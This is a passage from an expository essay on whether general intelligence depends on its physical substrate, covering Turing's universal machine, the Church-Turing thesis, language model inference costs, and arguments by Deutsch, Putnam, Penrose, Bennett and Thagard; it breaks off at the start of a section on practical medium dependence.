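# General intelligence and its hardware, and the speed and scale of future AI

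## Computers, substrates and the questions in dispute

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. The human brain, the one undisputed example, works using living cells. Computers use electric charge in silicon, and people have argued since the first electronic computers about whether one with the right program could also have general intelligence. This is an argument about whether the substrate matters, where the substrate of a mental or computational process is the physical material and machinery that carries it out. If intelligence is a matter of software, a machine that has it might run much faster than a brain, or in a great many copies, and people also disagree about how valuable that would be.

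Both arguments lean on some mathematics from 1936 and on a few facts about how present-day AI systems use their chips.

### Turing's machine

The mathematics comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which set out to describe exactly what a person does when computing a number by fixed rules. Turing's machine has a finite number of internal conditions and an endless paper tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine has only one square in view at a time. For each combination of condition and symbol in view, a table of rules determines what the machine prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it takes up next.

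Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. It needs four rules:

- In condition 1, print 0, move right, go to condition 2.
- In condition 2, move right, go to condition 3.
- In condition 3, print 1, move right, go to condition 4.
- In condition 4, move right, go back to condition 1.

(The extra moves skip every other square, which Turing kept free for rough notes.)

Turing then rewrote the table as a number. A condition is written as a 3 followed by 1s, and the number of 1s shows which condition it is. The rule for condition 1 becomes 3133253117, which means "in condition 1 (31), on a blank square (3), print 0 (32), move right (5), go to condition 2 (311), end of rule (7)." The number for the whole machine has 47 digits.

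Another machine can read a description written this way. Turing designed a universal machine, whose rules never change. Its tape starts with a description of some other machine, and it computes whatever that machine would have computed. To run the 0-and-1 machine, it keeps a record of what is on that machine's tape, which square is in view and which condition it is in. At the start, the recorded tape is blank and the condition is 1. The universal machine searches the description for the rule that begins 31 3, then writes out a new record with a 0 on the tape, the next square in view and condition 2. It prints the 0, looks for the rule that begins 311 3, and carries on. With a different description on its tape, the same machine does a different job. The searching and copying make it slower than the machine it imitates, but the output is identical.

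Universality is the ability to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer is universal except that its memory is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a bare-bones model of nearly every modern digital computer, with a memory that holds both instructions and data and a mechanism that carries out the instructions.

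### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical form

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person who works through it with paper and pencil. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at the thesis independently in 1936. Their definitions of computability looked nothing alike, but both cover exactly the same functions, as do several others, and nobody has found a counterexample to the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, consider the historical arguments for it more than sufficient, though they agree with Turing that these fall short of mathematical proof.

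The thesis is about a clerk following rules. It has no bearing on what a storm or a brain does, since nothing guarantees that a storm or a brain is following an effective method. For that one needs a stronger claim, which the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram put forward separately in 1985: a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, to any accuracy one cares to specify. This is the physical form of the thesis, or the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. (Deutsch's own version required perfect simulation. A Turing machine moves in discrete steps and classical physics is continuous, so Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer for the purpose.)

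Whether the physical form of the Church-Turing thesis is true depends on the laws of nature. *Quantum gravity computers* supports it with the fact that engineers routinely use computers to simulate cars in wind tunnels, and bridges before they are built. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed in 1981 that a familiar wave equation, started from computable conditions, can produce behaviour that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature, and the encyclopedia treats the physical form as an open question, though it has held up wherever anyone has been able to check. An opponent of machine intelligence who appeals to the possibility of uncomputable physics would have to show that brains exploit it.

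Even if the principle is true, it implies less than people often assume. It sets no limit on the time or memory a simulation may need. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, for instance, but the extra running time grows exponentially (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). The principle also doesn't provide a way to write the simulation. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and for their surroundings, and that no one can get them. They are responding to the common argument that nothing in principle stops a computer from simulating a brain, because the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems.

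That seems right about copying a brain particle by particle, but it is much weaker against a system that learns its abilities from examples, which needs no such measurements. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained system can learn only from the past, while human life keeps producing situations the past did not contain. But people can learn only from the past too, so Landgrebe and Smith still need to explain why brains cope with new situations and programs could not.

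### How a language model runs

The AI systems that people most often compare with human minds are language models, programs that read text and continue it. Each is built around a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training is the long and expensive process of setting the weights, and inference is running the finished model. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works through inference for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights.

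Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The network processes all of these in parallel and stores the results in what engineers call the KV cache, a fast-access record of the context (the text the model can attend to at once). Then the writing starts. One pass through the network gives a score to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, each waiting for the one before. (Some systems let a small model guess a few tokens ahead and have the large one check the guesses together, which saves some of the waiting.)

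Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A FLOP is one such operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's reference machine, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, is rated at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at low precision. In the writing stage, though, memory usually limits speed more than arithmetic does. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processors. They fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The chips have to fetch them again for every pass, which takes 0.87 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second.

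The speed of an AI system can mean its latency, which is how long one step or answer takes, or its throughput, which is how much work it does per second across all users. One fetch of the weights can serve many users at once, so adding users can raise throughput far more than latency. On Epoch AI's idealised figures for requests of 8,000 tokens, a rack with a single user writes about 1,150 tokens per second. With 869 users, the rack writes about 670,000 tokens per second, nearly 600 times as many, while each user waits about 50 percent longer for each token. The larger figure is the combined output of 869 separate conversations, and it would be a mistake to read it as the speed of one very quick thinker. Real racks are also slower than this. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the chips reached about 30 percent of their rated memory speed and lost a further 5 milliseconds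 per token to other delays.

A language model still fits Turing's scheme, because its weights are a long string of digits and its chips run a stored program.

### What counts as general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they shared. They arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It will serve as the working definition here. They also gave it a mathematical form:

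Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count more. The sum runs over all computable environments. No program can calculate K in general, so this definition can't be used as a test.

The formula doesn't refer to neurons, silicon or the resources a system uses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would score as well as a clever algorithm if it performed as well. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table covering every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Choi's own measure divides the logarithm of the number of independent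 outputs by the length of the system's description, which gives the table a score of practically zero. Ignoring resources does no harm when the question is what is possible, but it matters a great deal when the question is what anyone could build.

Deutsch (2019) offers a rival definition in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reserving the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, meaning new understanding of why things are as they are. For Deutsch, a system with general intelligence chooses and revises its own objectives. It could learn to win at chess and then decide it would rather invent another game. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only scores on a fixed goal, so it would not capture this ability. A machine could qualify under one definition and not the other, but neither specifies what the machine must be made of.

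In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, treat consciousness, the having of experiences, as independent of intelligence in principle. They add that the features theories link to consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to need, so evidence about one may sometimes bear on the other. The distinction matters because much of the philosophical debate about substrates is about experience. One example is the debate over functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, so that different materials could have the same state. Someone can reject functionalism about pain and still accept that a silicon machine could prove theorems or run a company.

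### Three questions that run together

People disagree about whether a material other than brain tissue could support general intelligence, whether it could do so at a practical cost, and how fast and in how many copies such an intelligence could then run. They often argue for an answer to one of these questions but draw a conclusion about another.

A substrate could support general intelligence and still be too slow to be useful. Turing remarked in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. Given the weights of a large language model and the rules for using them, he would produce the same tokens as a rack of chips. If a program of this size had general intelligence, then by Legg and Hutter's definition his paperwork would have it too, provided the environment waited for his replies. But if each token uses 30 billion weights, with two operations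 per weight, a man doing one operation per second, day and night, would take about 1,900 years to produce a single token.

More clerks would help up to a point, since they could split the multiplications in each pass, but they couldn't start on the next token until they had finished the previous one. Using chips instead of clerks lowers the cost to something a company can pay. This doesn't settle how much faster than a person the chips could think, or how many of them the world could make and power.

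Medium dependence is the claim that a capacity needs particular physical properties. The strong form holds that the capacity is impossible without them even in principle, while the weaker form holds only that achieving it without them would take too many resources to be practical. The example of the clerk doesn't count against the weaker form. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defends a view close to the weaker form, arguing that an algorithm can be logically valid and still run so wastefully on the wrong hardware that the system's intelligence suffers over long periods.

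### Four views

On whether the material matters, one camp holds that general intelligence is a property of software, which any universal computer could run with enough time and memory. The opposing camp holds that it depends on physical properties that brains have and digital computers lack, or could supply only at a ruinous price. (Landgrebe and Smith fit neither camp well, because their doubt is whether anyone could obtain the program, whatever was going to run it.)

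Optimists about hardware expect digital minds to think far faster than people and to run in enormous numbers, and to be far more capable as a result. Sceptics reply that the gains will level off, because doing experiments, dealing with other people and coordinating many copies all take time that faster thinking cannot remove.

A view on whether general intelligence depends on its physical material does not commit anyone to a view on the speed of future AI. Deutsch firmly believes that general intelligence is a matter of software, yet he thinks it is a fallacy to fear machines because their hardware keeps improving. He argues that the same technology will speed up human thought.

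## The case that general intelligence is a property of software

Deutsch's confidence that intelligence is software goes back to an argument in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published when only a handful of electronic computers existed. The one Turing used, at Manchester, could store about 165,000 bits, or some 20 kilobytes. Turing asked whether a digital computer with more storage, more speed and a suitable program could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator could not reliably tell it from a person. He called this the imitation game, and most people now call it the Turing test.

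### Turing's argument from universality

The argument applies Turing's universal machine of 1936 to anything that jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of position and lever, and a digital computer can follow the table.

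The same goes for a machine with many more states, as long as the computer can store its description and work fast enough. So if any machine of this type could do well in the imitation game, an ordinary digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program could too.

Turing used the same reasoning to argue that their use of electricity is not an important similarity between brains and computers. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the 1830s, would have run on wheels and cards and still been universal. Electricity makes a machine fast but doesn't expand what it can compute.

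Turing admitted that a brain doesn't jump between definite states, and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. He replied with the example of the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuously varying quantities. Asked for the value of π, it might give 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer could not predict which, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with sensible probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. This argument works only if the exact values don't matter to the performance. That seems very likely for brains, because neurons are warm and noisy, and a mind that depended on the twentieth decimal place of a voltage could hardly work from one moment to the next.

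### "Mainly one of programming"

Turing also estimated how much storage the machine would need. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The parts of a 1950 computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing expected engineers to make the further advances needed, so he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming."

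Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to his storage estimate.

Nobody succeeded by writing the whole program by hand. According to the description of a 2018 *Strachey Lecture* on why AI had proved so hard, researchers had by then spent orders of magnitude more effort than the 3,000 working years Turing estimated, and were still not close. Turing had wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets," and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing expected that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the pupil.

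Engineers now make language models in a fairly similar way. They write a short program, then set the weights through very long training instead of by hand. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model described earlier, fill 500 gigabytes, or 4 × 10^12 bits. That is 4,000 times Turing's figure for the imitation game, though well inside the range he quoted for the brain. Kimi can do a great deal besides chat, so the comparison doesn't prove that Turing's number was too low. It does suggest that he was right that finding the programs was the hard part, but wrong to think that hardware would have little to do with it, since people found them by using enormous amounts of computing to search.

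Turing conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature," and he spends most of the paper replying to objections. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, remembered it as propaganda more than as a penetrating piece of philosophy. The argument from universality is still sound, but it leaves open whether brains do anything that a digital machine can't imitate well enough.

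### Putnam and multiple realizability

In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that the material a mind is made of shouldn't matter. He was attacking the view that a mental state, such as pain, is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that anyone who believes this has to find a single physical state that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus all have whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Their nervous systems are so different that such a state probably doesn't exist. The animals instead share a state with the same function, which is caused by injury and makes the animal try to get away. Putnam compared this to the table of rules for a Turing machine, which describes what each state does but not what the machine is made of. Philosophers call the idea that different materials can have the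 same mental state multiple realizability, and it is the main support for functionalism.

Applying this to intelligence takes less argument than applying it to pain, because Legg and Hutter already define intelligence by what a system achieves. Under their definition, a silicon machine that learned and solved problems as well as a person would count as intelligent. The remaining question is whether such a machine is possible. Putnam's examples are only weak evidence that it is, because animals as different as crows, apes and octopuses all think with living neurons that signal in much the same way. These animals are good evidence that the arrangement of neurons can vary, since crows and apes both use tools although a crow's brain lacks the layered cortex of an ape's. Computers are better evidence that the material can vary, since they now do arithmetic, play chess and translate, all of which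 once required a brain.

Putnam gave up functionalism in the 1980s. One of his reasons was that two creatures could share a belief while running different programs, so a belief couldn't be identical to a state of any one program. This argument counts against functionalism as a theory of what beliefs are. It doesn't support the view that intelligence needs neurons, because it implies that minds depend even less on how they are built.

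### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another argument for software tries to get from a brain to a machine in small steps:

1. Replace one neuron in a person's brain with a tiny device that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals at the same times.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive just what they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before, and so does the person.
3. Replace another neuron, and then another. At no stage do the remaining neurons receive anything different.
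4. Eventually there are no neurons left. The muscles still get the same commands, so the person still talks, learns and solves problems as well as ever.
5. Those abilities therefore never depended on the neurons' material.

Nearly all the work happens in the first step. It assumes that someone could make a device that reproduces everything about a neuron that matters to the rest of the brain. That means much more than the rapid electrical pulses. Neurons also release slow chemical signals, respond to hormones, grow new connections and change as the person learns. If a device can do all this in the space available, the conclusion about intelligence follows almost automatically, because the argument has stipulated that behaviour stays the same. If some part of the job needs living tissue, the procedure fails at the first neuron. (This is where objections about energy and materials come in.)

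The argument also doesn't quite establish that software is enough. It ends with billions of devices working in parallel, and someone could accept that while denying that a digital computer could do the same job. The argument needs the further premise that each device's behaviour is computable. A single computer could then calculate what each device does in turn, though possibly far too slowly to hold a conversation.

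Philosophers have mostly used the neuron replacement thought experiment to argue about consciousness. Using it to argue about intelligence doesn't require the additional assumption, needed for consciousness, that a person's experience couldn't fade while everything they said stayed the same.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch goes further than Turing or Putnam, because he draws a conclusion about how far artificial minds could ever surpass people. The argument runs through several of his works. The physics is in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). The application to minds is in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, and in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes at length. Put together, it goes like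 this:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system in as much detail as anyone wants, given enough time and memory.
2. A brain is a finite physical system.
3. So there is a program that would give a universal computer all of a brain's abilities.
4. People are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained.
5. Being a universal explainer is all or nothing, and there is no higher level to reach.
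6. So an artificial mind could never understand something that people are unable to understand. It could differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.

The claim that intelligence is software depends only on the first three lines. Someone could reject the part about universal explainers and still accept that a computer could have general intelligence.

A proof can be valid even if a simulated mathematician wrote it. So for intelligence, there is little force in the objection that a simulated brain would lack a brain's abilities, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The philosopher John Searle raised a related objection, pointing out that people used to compare the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems. He thought the computer was just the latest metaphor. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch answers that the comparison with computers is not a metaphor,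 because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

### Is known physics computable?

That last statement is stronger than what Deutsch wrote in 1985. He said only that the principle was consistent with what physicists then knew about the interactions in nature, and he described it as an empirical claim, comparable to the conservation of energy. No single experiment can refute such a principle directly, because no one can check that all of the infinitely many programs fail to simulate a given system. Physicists can instead check whether each of their well-tested theories obeys it. Deutsch also stressed that logic alone doesn't rule out a device that computes things no Turing machine can. Even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that do arithmetic.

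Thirty years later, Nielsen (2015) reported in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* that nobody had deduced the principle from the laws of physics, even in a relaxed version that allows approximate simulation and quantum computers. One obstacle was that physicists had no theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity. John Preskill and colleagues had shown that quantum computers could efficiently simulate several simple quantum field theories, which are prototypes of the Standard Model of particle physics, and Nielsen thought a proof for the whole Standard Model might be a few years away. No one had done a complete analysis for general relativity.

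So the first premise is a well-supported principle of physics but not a theorem. The argument about minds doesn't need it to hold for black holes, only for warm, wet matter under ordinary gravity, such as a brain. The quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei describes that matter, and computers can in principle simulate it.

Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of the idea that brains use undiscovered physics. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch says that he and most other researchers in quantum computation find this implausible, but he doesn't give the reasons there. If brains were quantum computers of the kind known physics describes, the argument would still hold, though an ordinary chip might run the program too slowly to be useful.

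### Is "universal explainer" well defined?

Deutsch argues that people can understand anything. If we couldn't grasp something because we think too slowly or can't remember enough, computers would help, as pencil and paper already do. If no amount of automation would help, Deutsch thinks we would have to believe that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as no better than believing in the supernatural.

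The dilemma leaves out the possibility that part of the world has an explanation that some other mind could find and we couldn't, just as quantum theory has an explanation that chimpanzees will never find. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested this, and Deutsch was replying to him. Deutsch's answer has to be that chimpanzees can't create explanations at all, that we can, and that there is no higher level of ability than ours.

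This is what he means by a jump to universality. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers grow, while ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number. Similarly, a calculator that follows a fixed list of steps can do only a fixed set of jobs. With a large enough memory, and instructions that depend on what the memory contains, it can run any program. In both cases a small change makes the system universal in one step, and no later improvement makes it more universal.

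The idea that explaining works the same way is a guess, and Deutsch presents it as one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says other levels of universality are conceivable, and that he assumes "tentatively" that a mind can't acquire the attributes of a person separately. Universality has an exact meaning for computers, and you can check for it by giving a machine a description of another machine and seeing whether the outputs match. But nobody has a list of all possible explanations to check a mind against, or an agreed way to tell whether someone has understood one.

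One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably calculate a certain value of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become unimaginably large, and still have no grasp of the result. Another notes that we would be badly placed to discover the limits of human thought, because we couldn't think of anything beyond them. A defender correctly replies that Deutsch never claimed that following rules amounts to understanding. But if being able to run any program isn't the same as being able to explain anything, then Turing's mathematics, which nearly everyone accepts, doesn't support the claim about explanation. That claim has to rest instead on the record of science, which is encouraging but only a few centuries long, and can't include subjects that no one has thought of.

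There is a further problem with the idea that people could simply match an artificial mind's speed and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* Deutsch says that technology can equalise both. But owning a fast computer is different from being a mind that runs on one. A person has to read what the computer produces and think about it at the usual pace, while a program's own thinking speeds up when its chip does. To close that gap, people would have to move some of their thinking onto faster hardware, and nobody knows how to do that. (Whether a big enough difference in speed and memory amounts to a difference in kind is a separate question.)

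### What an existence proof is worth

If the first three premises are true, the program exists, but we still know very little about how to find it. Turing had in mind a program a billion bits long, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 300 million digits. Copying a brain would avoid searching through them, but Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can make the necessary measurements.

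Deutsch agrees that nobody knows how to write the program. In *Creative Blocks* he insists that artificial general intelligence must be possible, but says the field had made no progress towards it in sixty years. He argues that the answer can't be very complicated, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea is missing. But this argument only limits the size of the step from chimpanzee to human. Chimpanzees may already have most of what a general intelligence needs, such as vision, memory and the ability to plan a little way ahead, and a programmer starting from nothing would have to supply all that as well.

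The proof also doesn't establish how much computing power a program needs, so people who share Deutsch's view that the program is what counts can disagree widely about the hardware. One extreme position, attributed to Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, is that a 1 MHz machine would be enough with the right program. Such a machine's clock ticks a million times a second, about as fast as a home computer's in the late 1970s. Even if it completed one arithmetic operation at every tick, a language model that uses 30 billion weights per token would take about 17 hours to write one token on it and nearly two years to write a thousand-token answer.

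Minsky is right only if there can be a program that thinks as well as a person and needs many thousands of times less arithmetic than today's models. No one has shown whether such a program is possible, and Minsky's hunches about how hard it would be to create artificial intelligence did not hold up well. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in 1967 he expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest that science had ever taken on.

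### Deutsch and the language models

Deutsch has never thought that chatbots were on the way to general intelligence. *The Beginning of Infinity* says that even much better imitation of people would not lead there. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk he gave, says that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." In September 2025, in the episode *David Deutsch* of Sana's podcast, he said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of general intelligence. As hardware, he said, a brain and a computer are exactly the same, but computers lack one kind of program, which we don't yet understand even in principle. He said the first sign of it would be a theory of how it works, published before anyone built the machine.

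On 24 September 2025 (the date given in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a test of general intelligence to the physicist David Deutsch, in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it reached the answer. Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations," which is different from turning prompts into output.

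Models have since done a good deal of original mathematics, though the early results were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought that an expert could have got any one of these results with a few months' work.

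In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) lists this among several stunning results, along with two in cryptanalysis that Anthropic published in July and ten more in mathematics from OpenAI. But it judges the models of mid-2026 to be nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

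Deutsch can't easily reply that mathematics doesn't count, because he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that a mathematical discovery is a conjecture about what is necessarily true, and that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics. He could reply that people chose these problems and the models only worked on them, which is why the part of Altman's test about choosing the problem matters so much. He could also cite Collas (2026), who argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics, and that the real product is human understanding.

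These replies have some force. But Deutsch also made a claim about how general intelligence would be reached, and the evidence has turned against that claim. Systems that started out imitating human text have gradually improved until they could settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. They may or may not have made the jump to universality, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell without a testable definition of a universal explainer.

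The broader claim that intelligence is software holds up better against these results than Deutsch's version does. All of the results came from programs running on ordinary chips. They also provide information about cost, which no argument from universality could. Collas puts the cost of solving some long-open problems at a few thousand dollars in tokens.

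## The case that the material matters

The strong form of medium dependence is the claim that no digital computer could match a brain, even in principle. It contradicts the argument from universality, and few people defend it. The best-known defense is by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

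Penrose starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply mechanically, as long as F covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. A proof of G(F) in F would lead to a contradiction, so F has no such proof, and G(F) is true.

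Penrose's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose F contains every method by which human mathematicians can establish truths about numbers.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove G(F).
3. Mathematicians who follow Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So they can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition.
5. So no program contains all of human mathematical understanding.

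The standard reply is that mathematicians can't see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of their own mathematical thinking, which might run to billions of symbols, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. Even experts can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, when the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it was inconsistent.

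Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that what matters is what they would accept after enough reflection. This doesn't help much, because they would still need to know that their reflection could never end in a contradiction. Turing had already replied to the objection from Gödel's theorem in 1950, saying that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

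If Penrose were right, brains would have to use physics that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't be enough, since a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, however slowly. Penrose therefore looks to the undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that quantum-gravity effects occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Deutsch finds such proposals implausible. The usual objection is that brains are too warm and wet for delicate quantum states. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these states would last less than a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but nobody has found a brain doing anything uncomputable.

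### Software and whatever runs it

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues against the idea of intelligent software without appealing to exotic physics. A program on a disk does nothing by itself. Hardware has to interpret it, and the result has to affect the world. If the program is f₁, the interpreter f₂ and the surroundings f₃, then what happens is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about how well f₁ performs on its own is incomplete. Bennett thinks that people who picture software as a mind that could inhabit any machine are repeating Descartes' separation of mind and body, and calls this mistake computational dualism.

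The main example is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter designed to be as intelligent as possible. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience and gives the most weight to those with the shortest programs. Which programs are shortest depends on the programming language (as does K in Legg and Hutter's formula). When an agent only has to predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but an agent that acts can do far worse. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in a badly chosen language, a very short program could describe a world that permanently punishes any departure from some pointless routine. AIXI would then stick to the routine and never discover its mistake. So AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it is scored using its own language.

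Bennett treats the agent, its body and its surroundings as one system, and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. Any such system can register and express only certain facts, which make up its vocabulary. It should pick a rule that fits its examples and is no more specific than necessary. The best possible performance would require a vocabulary containing every fact about the environment, which no finite system has. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

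The criticism of AIXI is correct, but the limit applies to every finite system, including brains, and Bennett doesn't calculate how close a brain or a chip comes to it. Software's need for an interpreter also matters little in practice, because manufacturers take great care to make a program give the same answers on every chip of a given design. A machine's sensors and limbs may matter much more, but engineers can attach those to a computer.

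### The energy argument

The weaker claim, that other materials would cost too much, has more defenders. Turing's imaginary machine has an endless tape and no power supply, and Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that leaving out the power supply has misled philosophers. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Real information processing depends on energy. A human brain has about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy. Our ancestors could afford brains that large only after they learned to cook, perhaps 1.5 million years ago, which let them get more energy from the same food.
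2. Energy depends on the material. Neurons use glucose and chips use electric current, and the amounts they need for similar work are very different. Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated in 2020 that running a brain-sized artificial network on the computers of the day would use half a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power plant.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
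4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this argument isn't strictly deductive, because dependence may not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. His definition of "depends" is also a problem. He says that A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A. By that definition, a courier firm's work depends on fuel, and the fuel depends on its vans' engines, yet a diesel van and an electric van can deliver the same parcels. The premises show that the material affects how fast a system thinks and how much energy it uses. They don't show that the material affects which problems the system could solve, so the last step doesn't follow.

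Thagard's best answer is that a difference in speed or energy use can become a difference in kind if it is large enough. An animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten, and a computer that uses too much electricity gets switched off. This is true, but how large the difference must be depends on the resources available. An animal has to live on what it can find, whereas a company can buy the output of a power station. The half-gigawatt estimate is also for a network as big as a brain, and nobody knows whether a program with a brain's abilities has to be that big.

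The same considerations lead Thagard to reject the neuron replacement argument. Silicon parts would be too large for the skull, have the wrong timing and need a different power supply. He compares them with artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in a patient in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only as a stopgap. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever perform the operation. But the philosopher David Chalmers allows the replacement parts to be processes in a computer outside the head, linked to the brain by some kind of transmission, so the objection about size isn't decisive.

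Thagard concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and he leaves it to experiment to determine whether computers can do what human thought does.

### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, gives the most careful version of the claim about cost. What a system can do is practically medium independent if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

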